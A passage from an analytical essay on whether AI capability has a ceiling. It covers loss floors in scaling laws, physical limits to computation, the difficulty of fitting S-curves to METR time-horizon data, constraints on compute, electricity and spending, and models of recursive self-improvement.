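The estimated distance between Chinchilla's loss and the floor shrank by about a third because the estimate of the floor rose. The model itself was unchanged, and its predicted loss hardly moved. With the unrounded 2022 coefficients, the original distance is 0.23, and the reduction is still nearly a third. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of the floor, E, at 0.03, which is about a fifth of the remaining distance.

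These numbers are out of date, as developers have long since moved on from Chinchilla. Later work has mostly shown that such curves are hard to estimate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the practical advice from 2022 on balancing model size against data, but that balance doesn't depend on E. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on such formulas, found that choices about the formula, the training and the fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions.

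In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for other curves that fit each of four published sets of training results at least as well as the usual method's curve. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest training run, the computing needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another. Part of the spread came from the usual method stopping short of the best fit. But on artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. A curve that falls quickly toward a high floor can look the same, over the range with data, as one that falls slowly toward a low floor.

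Each value of E also applies only to one body of text and one way of dividing it into tokens. For example, E is lower for legal boilerplate than for poetry.

Even an exact value for E wouldn't show how close a model was to the limit of its ability. A model guessing at random among 32,000 possible tokens would have a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.4. Chinchilla had come 97% of the way from that loss to E according to the 2022 coefficients, and 98% according to the 2024 ones. GPT-4, a stronger model released a year later, got only 27% on the AGI score.

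One reason for the mismatch is that the loss is an average over all tokens, so a large gain in problem-solving may barely lower it. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a model improves from giving the right answer a 10% probability to giving it 90%. The average loss falls by ln 9 / 1,000, or 0.0022, which is about 1% of Chinchilla's remaining distance.

Loss also measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, which can differ from its ability. A model could learn to write better proofs than those in its training text, perhaps by practising on problems that a computer can check, and this might even make it worse at predicting ordinary writing. Perfect prediction, though, could require more than human ability. An author can multiply two large primes and print the product followed by the factors, but to predict the factors from the product, a model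 must solve a much harder problem than the author did.

### What physics allows

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) calculates the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. In quantum mechanics, a logical operation that takes time Δt needs an average energy of at least πħ/(2Δt), where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. A computer's maximum speed is therefore 2/(πħ) times its energy. The total energy of a kilogram of matter, mc², is 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise this limit.

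Such a machine would be extremely hard to build. It would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would require about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd also considers a computer made of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. Its limit is about 10^40 operations per second.

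Heat sets another limit on computing. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A computer could avoid this limit in principle, because Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any calculation can be carried out in reversible steps, which erase nothing. In practice, a computer still has to erase bits to correct its errors.

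Suppose, in round figures, that a kilogram of today's AI hardware performs 10^16 operations per second and uses 1,000 watts. Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter is 10^24 times higher, or 80 doublings away, and his ultimate limit is 115 doublings away. Each operation uses about 35 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. These gaps are somewhat too large, because a single arithmetic operation on a chip involves many logical operations on bits, but correcting for that would shrink them by only a few powers of ten. Limits on chips, power and money will matter long before these physical limits do.

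Of the four ceilings, therefore, only the physical one both can be calculated and applies to all AI systems, at least per kilogram of hardware. But operations per second are an input to capability, and the same number of operations can produce very different results. To sort a million records, a simple method needs up to about a trillion comparisons and a good method about 20 million. A computer using the good method can therefore keep up with a computer 50,000 times as fast that uses the simple one.

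AI also looks far from the physical ceiling but close to the loss floor. By the 2024 coefficients, halving both reducible terms requires a model about 7.3 times as large and about 6.7 times as much text. That takes about 49 times as much computing, since training computation is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of text. If the formula held that far and enough text existed, 10^24 times as much computing would be enough for 14 halvings, which would bring a successor to Chinchilla within about 0.00001 of the floor. The entire increase in computing up to Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter would then cover only about the last 2% of the scale of loss. In checkers, more computing wouldn't improve the result of perfect play.

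### Whether extra intelligence keeps paying

People disagree about how much a system far above human level would gain from more intelligence. Those who expect steadily smaller gains can point to weather forecasting, where small errors grow exponentially because the atmosphere is chaotic. If the errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by ten doublings, or 20 days, and the next thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. Greater intelligence doesn't help without better measurements. Many planning problems are similar. If each additional item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more items.

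Experiments also take time. Suppose 30% of the time in a drug project goes into waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, the project would be only about 3.3 times as fast (1/0.3).

Even a perfect reasoner can't make up for information it hasn't been given. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and points to them one at a time. The player gets the note by answering "yes" and loses it by answering "no". After twelve rounds any sensible player will say "yes", but in the thirteenth round the stranger shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter use the story to explain why their measure rewards good reasoning rather than luck. The player's missing information is also a reason to share the doubts in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on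 Artificial Superintelligence* about relying on Occam's razor.

The best reply is that a more intelligent system wouldn't have to solve these problems directly. A thermostat can keep a house warm without a forecast of next month's temperature, because it measures and corrects as it goes. The 30% in the drug example could also fall. A better researcher might choose more informative experiments, run more at once and drop the hopeless ones early. If half the waiting turned out to be unnecessary, the limit would rise from 3.3 to 6.7. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, can predict the shapes of many proteins that would otherwise take months of laboratory work to determine, though it learned to do so from decades of such work.

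Small gains in foresight can also have large effects. The number of possible continuations in chess grows exponentially with each move ahead, so much faster computers could look only a few moves further. That was still enough to beat the world champion without solving the game.

Chess is a good example for the optimists because both players see the whole board and a computer can try out any move with very little computation. Medicine is harder because simulations of the human body are poor and patients take time to respond to treatment. I expect returns from better reasoning to fall sooner there than in mathematics or software, where an AI system can check much of its own work. How much sooner depends mainly on how many experiments better reasoning can replace. Researchers could test this by giving teams with older and newer models the same laboratory problem and counting the experiments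 each team needs.

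## Estimating the ceiling from the shape of the curve

None of the theoretical limits above human level gives a usable value of K, the ceiling, for a quantity such as the time horizon. The other way to estimate K is to fit an S-curve to past results and read off the height at which it flattens. This works fairly well once the data show much of the flattening. Before that, curves with very different ceilings fit the data about equally well, and which one the fitting procedure returns depends on factors that have little to do with AI.

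### How little an early curve bends

A logistic curve begins as the exponential K·e^(r(t − t0)) and then falls below it. Dividing the logistic formula by that exponential gives

1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t0))) = 1 − p

where p is again the fraction of the ceiling reached. The curve is therefore 5% below the exponential when it has reached 5% of its ceiling, and 40% below at 40%. (This is the gap that defined Modis's knee, now measured against the exponential instead of the S-curve.)

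A forecaster would need more precise measurements than METR's to see exponential growth start to bend into an S-curve. METR's January 2026 revision estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. Suppose the exponential trend had predicted 320 minutes for a model of that date. If progress were instead following a logistic S-curve and had reached 40% of its ceiling, the true horizon would be 192 minutes, which is still inside the interval.

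Averaging over several models reduces the error, but slowly. An interval that wide corresponds to a standard error of about 0.37 in the natural logarithm of the horizon. If the errors were independent, detecting the shortfall would take two or three models at 40% of the ceiling and about 50 at 10%. METR's errors aren't independent, because every model attempts the same tasks. The forecaster also has to estimate the exponential from the same data, so the bend will lower the fitted growth rate and make the shortfall look smaller.

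The early data do determine something. Long before the midpoint, the logistic formula is nearly

x(t) = K·e^(−r·t0) · e^(rt)

so the data fix the growth rate r and the product K·e^(−r·t0), but not K and t0 separately. Someone can multiply the ceiling by ten, move the midpoint later by ln 10 / r, and get the same early curve. If the quantity doubles every four months, that shift is about 13 months. In the table, all three curves describe a horizon that is doubling every four months and stands at about five hours in month 0.

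| Month | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| −24 | 4.7 min | 4.7 min | 4.7 min |
| −12 | 37.5 min | 37.5 min | 37.3 min |
| 0 | 5.0 h | 5.0 h | 4.8 h |
| 12 | 40 h | 38 h | 29 h |
| 24 | 320 h | 242 h | 76 h |
| 36 | 2,560 h | 719 h | 96 h |

After two years of data, the two S-curves differ by about 4%. Two years later they differ by a factor of three.

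### A ceiling from three censuses

*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that three perfect samples determine a logistic curve completely, since the formula has only three unknowns. In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed did almost exactly this for the population of the United States. They passed a logistic curve through the censuses of 1790, 1850 and 1910, which had counted 3.929, 23.192 and 91.972 million people. For three equally spaced values a, b and c, the ceiling is

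K = b·(ab + bc − 2ac) / (b² − ac)

and these figures give 197 million. By that estimate, the country had reached 47% of its maximum population in 1910.

For thirty years, up to 1950, the curve stayed within 4% of every census. Then the population passed the supposed maximum in the late 1960s and reached 331 million in the 2020 census. The accurate forecasts had not confirmed the ceiling, because a curve with a much higher ceiling could have produced nearly the same forecasts for decades.

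The same calculation, done in 1850 with the censuses of 1790, 1820 and 1850, would have given a ceiling of 431 million. The next table shows the effect of changing the middle census figure by 1% in each case.

| Censuses used | Middle count 1% lower | As counted | Middle count 1% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790, 1850, 1910 | 205 million | 197 million | 191 million |
| 1790, 1820, 1850 | no ceiling | 431 million | 219 million |

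A 1% error barely changes the estimated ceiling when the data reach nearly half of it. With only the early data, the same error halves the estimate or leaves no ceiling at all, because b² − ac is close to zero whenever growth is close to exponential. Few AI measurements are accurate to 1%.

Defenders of S-curves can reply that the United States was a poor subject. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) requires a stable, well-defined "species" competing for a limited resource, and Modis thinks the isolated Soviet Union met this condition better than the United States, which kept absorbing immigrants. This defence is reasonable, but it makes AI an even less promising subject. GPT-2 and GPT-5 differ in size, training and the tools they can use, so it is hard to treat them as one species multiplying within a fixed niche.

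### What simulated curves show

More data points don't solve the problem if they all come from the early part of the curve. To test this, one can generate points from a known logistic curve, add random noise and refit the curve after each new point. The estimated ceiling is very inaccurate during the exponential phase. The fit can still be wrong in the steep middle of the curve, with more than 40 points, and it settles only when the points begin to level off. The method should do worse on real data, which rarely come from a perfect logistic curve.

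Fits to completed S-curves look impressive, which may be why people trust fits to unfinished ones. But a completed curve includes both the growth and the slowdown. Data from the growth phase contain little information about how strongly growth will slow, and data from the late phase contain little about how fast it began. Forecasts therefore tend to be poor unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it.

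Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis tried to put numbers on the uncertainty in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). They fitted about 35,000 simulated curves, varying the noise and how much of the curve the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling will be accurate to within 20%, with 90% confidence. (Modis later gave the confidence as 95%.)

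METR's horizons are far from meeting the 10% condition. Nobody can check the other condition, that the data cover half of the curve, without knowing the ceiling. A forecaster can therefore use the rule only with outside evidence about the ceiling, or after growth has visibly slowed.

The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis, who estimates that he fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves in 22 years, reports that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisy data make this worse. He therefore ran several fits, varying the weight on recent data, and kept the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He calls this bad luck, and 18% was within the error he expected. But if a careful user still gets ceilings that are too low, someone who runs a standard fit once should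 expect at least as much error.

### The dispute over METR's horizons

METR considered an S-curve and rejected it. According to Ge and colleagues, METR reported in an appendix to its original paper that a fitted S-curve had its inflection point far in the future. The current appendix gives no date for the inflection point. Kwa and colleagues note there that the start of any logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential. Without signs of levelling off, they write, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". They had only 12 frontier models, and a two-parameter exponential already explained at least 96% of the variation, so they thought a more flexible curve would probably fit the noise.

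Kwa and colleagues also doubt that the horizon must have a ceiling. An AI that could complete 80% of the tasks that human experts can do, however long those tasks were, would have an infinite 80% horizon, though it wouldn't be infinitely capable. To get there, the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point, so the present trend could end in faster growth instead of levelling off.

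Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania fitted their S-curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and estimated the inflection date as 6 June 2025. They compared the S-curve with METR's exponential and with three versions of a two-part model, which treats an AI model's basic ability and its reasoning as separate technologies. The last column below gives the square root of their reported error, in minutes.

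| Curve | What the fit tried to minimise | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | errors in minutes | 27 | 5 min |
| Two-part, S-curves | errors in predicting success on tasks | 204 | 14 min |
| METR's exponential | errors in the logarithm of the horizon | 340 | 18 min |
| Two-part, flexible splines | errors in predicting success on tasks | 512 | 23 min |
| Two-part, exponentials | errors in predicting success on tasks | 2,875 | 54 min |

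The single S-curve scores much better than the other curves, but it is the only one fitted to minimize error in minutes, which is the measure the table uses for every curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also say it isn't rigorous to compare models with different numbers of parameters on the same data used to fit them.

Measuring a curve's fit by squared errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. If the curve misses a horizon of 160 minutes by 20%, the squared error is 1,024. If it misses a horizon of 4 minutes by 20%, the squared error is only 0.64, a ratio of 1,600 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, the two misses count equally. A rough refit of the S-curve to the horizons METR had published by then gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, while METR's estimate was several minutes. This large proportional error adds very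 little to the total squared error in minutes.

The two-part exponential model in the bottom row of the table includes METR's plain exponential as a special case, in which reasoning contributes almost nothing. It could therefore have done at least as well as METR's curve if it had been fitted to minimise errors in minutes. Instead, its error is more than eight times as large, so the table partly ranks fitting methods rather than shapes of growth. Refitting the plain exponential to minimise squared errors in minutes cuts its error from 340 to roughly 90. The S-curve's error is still lower, but by a factor of about three instead of twelve, and the S-curve has one more adjustable number.

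### The fitted ceiling and the models that passed it

Ge and colleagues plot their ceiling but don't give its value. The same rough refit puts it at about 3.5 hours, with an error close to the 27 they report. Setting the ceiling higher and refitting the other two parameters makes the fit only slightly worse.

| Ceiling | Inflection | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 hours | June 2025 | 5 min |
| 5 hours | late September 2025 | 6 min |
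| 8 hours 20 minutes | March 2026 | 8 min |
| none (exponential) | none | 9 min |

The differences in the last column are tiny compared with METR's uncertainty about a single recent model. The November 2025 data were therefore consistent with an inflection five months earlier, four months later, or not at all. Quoting the June date to the day made a very uncertain estimate look precise.

By the time the preprint appeared in February 2026, METR had already published a first estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, made on its old suite of tasks. This was above the 3.5-hour ceiling but didn't refute it alone, since even the narrower interval in METR's January revision starts at 170 minutes. Later estimates were much higher, at about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

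Those later figures come from METR's enlarged suite, so comparing them directly with the old ceiling would exaggerate the failure. The change raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11% and the estimate for GPT-5 by 56%, from 137 to 214 minutes. Raising the ceiling by 56% would put it at about 5.5 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so it just includes that value, but Mythos is at nearly three times the adjusted ceiling, so the plateau implied by the single S-curve did not happen.

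Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the fit first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Second place goes to solar power forecasts that kept predicting growth would level off while it continued, and third to United Nations projections that kept predicting falling birth rates would stabilise. The essay is right that people often predict a bend too early, but a collection of failures can't show how often, and the airspeed records it uses as an example did level off, at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. The essay suggests using a trend's age, instead of a fitted bend, as a default guide to how long the trend will last.

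Ge and colleagues said their goal was to show how fragile the forecasts of exponential growth were, "not to establish a rigorous forecast", and they called continued exponential growth plausible. New models have since passed their ceiling, which doesn't contradict either statement. Their fit also supports the point about fragility, since it shows how easily a small change of method can turn a steady trend into a plateau.

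But they also claimed more than fragility. Their conclusion describes the growth as "plateauing or possibly linear", and they made the title stronger. The February preprint's title raised the question of whether AI capabilities were increasing exponentially and offered "a competing hypothesis". The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is titled "Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Its abstract repeats that the inflection is in the past and that they intend no rigorous forecast, and it calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The disclaimer covers the fitted dates but not the title's claim that growth is not exponential, which the fit was too weak to support.

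### Several S-curves multiplied together

The two-part model is more interesting than the single S-curve, because it offers a reason for both the past growth and a future plateau. Ge and colleagues multiply a model's base ability by a factor for reasoning:

h = γ1 · b · (1 + γ2 · r)

Here h is the horizon, b is base ability, r is reasoning ability, and the γs are constants. For models without reasoning training, r is zero. In the main version, b and r each follow an S-curve over time. The idea is that base ability levelled off as larger training runs became too expensive, but the total kept rising because companies began training models to reason step by step at the same time.

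The fit puts the inflection for base ability at 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. It puts the inflection for reasoning at 6 June 2026, exactly a year after that of the single S-curve. Dividing up the process differently therefore gives quite different dates for when growth starts to slow.

They also prove a theorem about a simplified model, the product of k S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints:

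f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

where x is time and α, the spacing, is at least 2. Before time 0 the product grows about as fast as e^(kx). After the last midpoint it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In between, it follows roughly

exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²)

which is still growing, but more and more slowly in percentage terms.

A simpler way to see this is to add growth rates. A logistic curve grows at the rate r(1 − p), and the growth rate of a product is the sum of its parts' rates. If three widely spaced S-curves each start with a growth rate of 1, their product starts at 3, then drops to about 2 after the first midpoint, about 1 after the second, and nearly zero after the third, so the product's graph is steepest at the beginning on a logarithmic axis.

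METR's graph doesn't have this shape, because the horizon has doubled faster since 2024 than before. The fitted two-part model can allow for a speed-up because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning contribute almost nothing until it arrives. The theorem omits the "1 +" and treats all the component technologies as growing from the start. It proves that a fixed set of improving technologies eventually stops producing growth, but it doesn't show that AI has such a fixed set. If researchers keep adding new technologies, their product can keep growing. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, and they leave that question to others.

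Modis also points out that a large S-curve can consist of a series of smaller ones. Even a correct fit may then find only the ceiling of the technology in use. Airspeed records are again an example. Propeller aircraft had a maximum speed, and a good fit to their records would not have shown how fast jets could fly.

The later results are harder to use against the two-part model. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so the results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos can't be used to distinguish them, and METR's suite had become unreliable for the best models by the time the two curves diverged. The ECI offers indirect evidence. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate has halved by the inflection point. Since the ECI should rise steadily when the horizon grows by a steady percentage, a reasoning inflection in June 2026 should have slowed the ECI noticeably by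 then. But it rose at about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, slightly above Epoch's trend. This counts against the suggested date, though it isn't decisive because the ECI uses different tests.

### Bends that come from the tasks

Even a clear bend in METR's data might be due more to the tasks than to AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* estimates how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI and compares that difficulty with how long the task takes people. Difficulty mostly rises in step with the logarithm of the time, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder than shorter ones. A small improvement can therefore take a model through that whole range, and raising its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

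If ability improved steadily, the horizon would rise quickly through the easy range and then more slowly. Someone who fitted an S-curve to that stretch might mistake the slowdown for an approaching ceiling. The two statisticians who did this analysis don't dispute the overall exponential growth in METR's data, but they warn that tasks longer than those in the current suite could again be unusually similar in difficulty, or get harder unusually quickly. In the second case, horizons would flatten while models kept improving at the same pace.

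### A setting where the fits work better

Researchers have had more success estimating ceilings for a single training process. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the results with the formula

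R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems that the model solves, R0 is its starting value, and C is the amount of computing used. A is the ceiling, Cmid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply R rises. This is the logistic curve again, with the logarithm of computing in place of time.

In the main test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half followed it closely. They also fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger model's training, and the model followed that curve up to 45,000. Ge and colleagues could not run this kind of test, because the data needed to check their curve will not exist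 for another few years.

The controlled setting also removes much of the noise. Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the training data fixed, so each curve describes one process, whereas METR's points come from different companies using different methods. After every 100 steps of training, they had the model answer each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times. A run of 7,400 steps therefore gave about 74 measurements, each based on 16,000 answers, compared with 15 models in the fit to METR's data. Unlike a time horizon, R is a share of problems solved, so they knew from the start that it had a ceiling no higher than 100%.

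Each of these ceilings is the limit of a particular training recipe, and the same model can have a higher ceiling under a different recipe. When Khatri and colleagues reduced rounding errors by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same model and the same problems. Other choices, such as the formula that training tries to optimise, also changed A. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings.

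The difficulty of separating a ceiling from continued growth hasn't disappeared either. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only late in training, far beyond what most research teams can afford. Some researchers therefore use a simpler formula,

R = R0 + b · log(C/Cref)

where b is a constant and Cref is a reference amount of computing. This formula has no ceiling, so it must fail eventually, because no model can solve more than all of the problems. Yet over the range with data, both formulas explained more than 99% of the variation on average. Their forecasts were very reliable for up to twice the computing in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning, where the results of training are noisier.

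## Judging how long growth can last from its causes

Someone who knows what drives a process can sometimes predict its limit long before growth slows. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an epidemic in his essay on failed S-curve forecasts. A forecaster who knows how fast an infection spreads and how many people can still catch it can estimate the total number of cases while almost everyone is healthy. The equivalent for AI is to estimate when each of its inputs (chips, money, electricity, data and research) will run short. Unlike capability, most of these inputs have units with a true zero, such as dollars or watts, and limits that people can at least estimate.

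Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolating a trend often works better for tasks AI can already do a little, while reasoning from causes works better for tasks it can't do at all. A 2016 table by the researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do mentioned neither programming nor mathematics, so nobody could have extrapolated AI's progress in them from that table.

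### How fast the inputs are growing

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates for several inputs to AI progress. The computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If training runs used 2% of that capacity today and both rates continued, they would need all of it in under 13 years.

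Companies have some slack before then. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Moving all of it to a single run would allow a tenfold increase, or about 18 months of growth at the usual rate, but would stop the experiments that improve the next model.

Electricity could run short sooner. If computing per watt improves by 40% a year (an assumption for illustration), computing that grows 3.3-fold a year would need 2.4 times as much power each year, or ten times as much in under three years. Local opposition is already a constraint, and in the United States it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

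Nobody has good figures for the growth of training data. If computing grows 4.5-fold each year and developers increase model size and text in equal proportion, they need about 2.1 times as much text each year. A developer already using a tenth of all usable text would then run out in about three years. Models can also learn by practising on problems, but this works best where a computer can check the answers.

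Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Estimates of its growth range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. It has no known overall limit, but some parts of it are limited. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its efficiency. Some evidence suggests that new methods help large training runs more than small ones, so algorithmic progress might slow if training runs stopped growing.

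| Input | Growth per year | Nearest constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per training run | 4–5× | supply of chips |
| World AI computing capacity | 3.3× | electricity and money |
| Electricity for AI | about 2.4× (illustrative) | grid connections and local opposition |
| Training text | about 2.1× (illustrative) | stock of human writing |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5–10× | large experiments |
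| Capital spending by four companies | 1.8× | cash from operations |

### When spending would reach 5% of world output

The last row of the table comes from the plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*, the four companies planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and 5% of that is $6 trillion, or 8.3 times the planned spending. At 77% a year, reaching it would take

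ln 8.3 / ln 1.77 = 2.12 / 0.571 = 3.7 years

or about four months longer if world output itself grows by 5% a year. Nothing makes 5% an absolute limit. But investment of every kind takes up about a quarter of world output, so the four companies would be making a fifth of all the world's investment.

Growth will probably slow before that. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the companies' October plans at $720–740 billion and thinks a trillion dollars in 2027 is likely. That would be a rise of about 37%, and at that rate spending would take 6.7 years to reach 5% of world output.

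Cash is the nearest constraint on growth. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish report on the companies' accounts, compares their investment with the cash their businesses generated. In the first nine months of 2026, they invested $496.7 billion and generated $498 billion. A year earlier, the cash they generated exceeded their investment by $144 billion. If that cash keeps growing at its recent rate of 24% a year while investment grows at 77%, they will be short by about $460 billion in 2027 and $1.25 trillion in 2028.

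They can borrow the difference for a while. These four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. But Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that large technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their latest results. Investors could therefore end the 77% growth long before spending nears 5% of world output.

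A dollar also doesn't always buy the same amount of computing. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to rising memory chip prices, which increase its spending without adding any computing.

The 3.7 years is therefore a rough limit on how long spending, one input to AI progress, can keep growing at its 2026 rate. It does not limit capability, because if spending levelled off at $6 trillion a year, companies would still buy that much equipment every year, and chips and algorithms could keep improving.

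### What slower growth in computing would do

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) try to predict growth in METR's time horizon from growth in computing. In their model, the horizon depends on training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves through experiments, which also need computing. Since the horizon and OpenAI's research computing had both grown at steady rates up to 2025, they conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so the horizon would grow half as fast if computing did.

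OpenAI's projections at the time implied that its computing would grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model's 50% horizon reaches one month of work in 2033 instead of 2029. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than it would if the trend continued, because more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in size. The horizon rose with computing roughly as predicted, with some flattening among the largest models, but two families are not much evidence. Since 2024, horizons have also doubled in much less time than the seven months the model assumes. If growth in computing didn't speed up as well, the two growth rates are no longer proportional, but outsiders have little data on training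 computation after 2024.

The model also assumes that computing, not researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. It therefore rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing research themselves.

### Shorter generations

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines that possibility by focusing on generation time, the time an AI system takes to help produce a better one. Many economic models treat improvement as continuous, so they can't distinguish larger gains per generation from shorter generations.

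Suppose a measure of capability starts at 1 and doubles with each generation, and the first generation takes 12 months. In the table, each later generation takes either the same time as the one before or half as long. In the last two columns, generations stop getting shorter at 3 months, and the final column also has a capability ceiling of 1,000.

| Month | Always 12 months | Halving without limit | Halving down to 3 months | The same, with a ceiling |
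|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 24 | 4 | infinite | 16 | 16 |
| 36 | 8 | – | 256 | 204 |
| 48 | 16 | – | 4,096 | 804 |

The third column reaches infinity because 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 24 months, so infinitely many generations fit into two years. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in a finite time only if the sum of the generation times is finite and the sum of the gains is infinite. If the times shrank more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum would be infinite, and capability would stay finite at every date, however large the gains.

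Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the initial training of a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but those gains would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same. Ord therefore thinks progress could plausibly be faster than exponential while generations were getting shorter, then exponential at a high rate once they reached their minimum length, before leveling off as capability approached a ceiling.

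That ceiling could be far below any ultimate physical limit. It might come from the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, a lack of training data in some fields, or weaknesses in the AI system that started the process.

The model describes possible shapes of growth but not when they would happen, because nobody knows the minimum generation time or the ceiling. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether they are getting shorter. Rising growth rates alone wouldn't show that growth would become infinite by some date. A measure that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could continue that pattern forever and still be finite at every date.

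### Whether the feedback sustains itself

The fast exponential phase also requires each generation to keep adding the same proportional gain. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's help with research is now strong enough to keep accelerating progress if computing and human staff stop growing. Their condition is

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

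They put the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They take the last term from the ECI, which rises by about 6.5 points when training computation increases by a factor of 2.718, and they assume better algorithms have the same effect. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each ECI point has to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

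They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive. Spreading this gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 gives ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The product is then 0.56, so they judge the feedback too weak to sustain itself.

The ECI's arbitrary units don't affect this result. If Epoch made each point twice as large, the effect on research per point would double and the number of points gained from better algorithms would halve. But the result is sensitive to the other estimates, as the next table shows.

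| Algorithmic efficiency per year | Staff twice as productive | Staff four times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10× | 0.59 | 1.18 |

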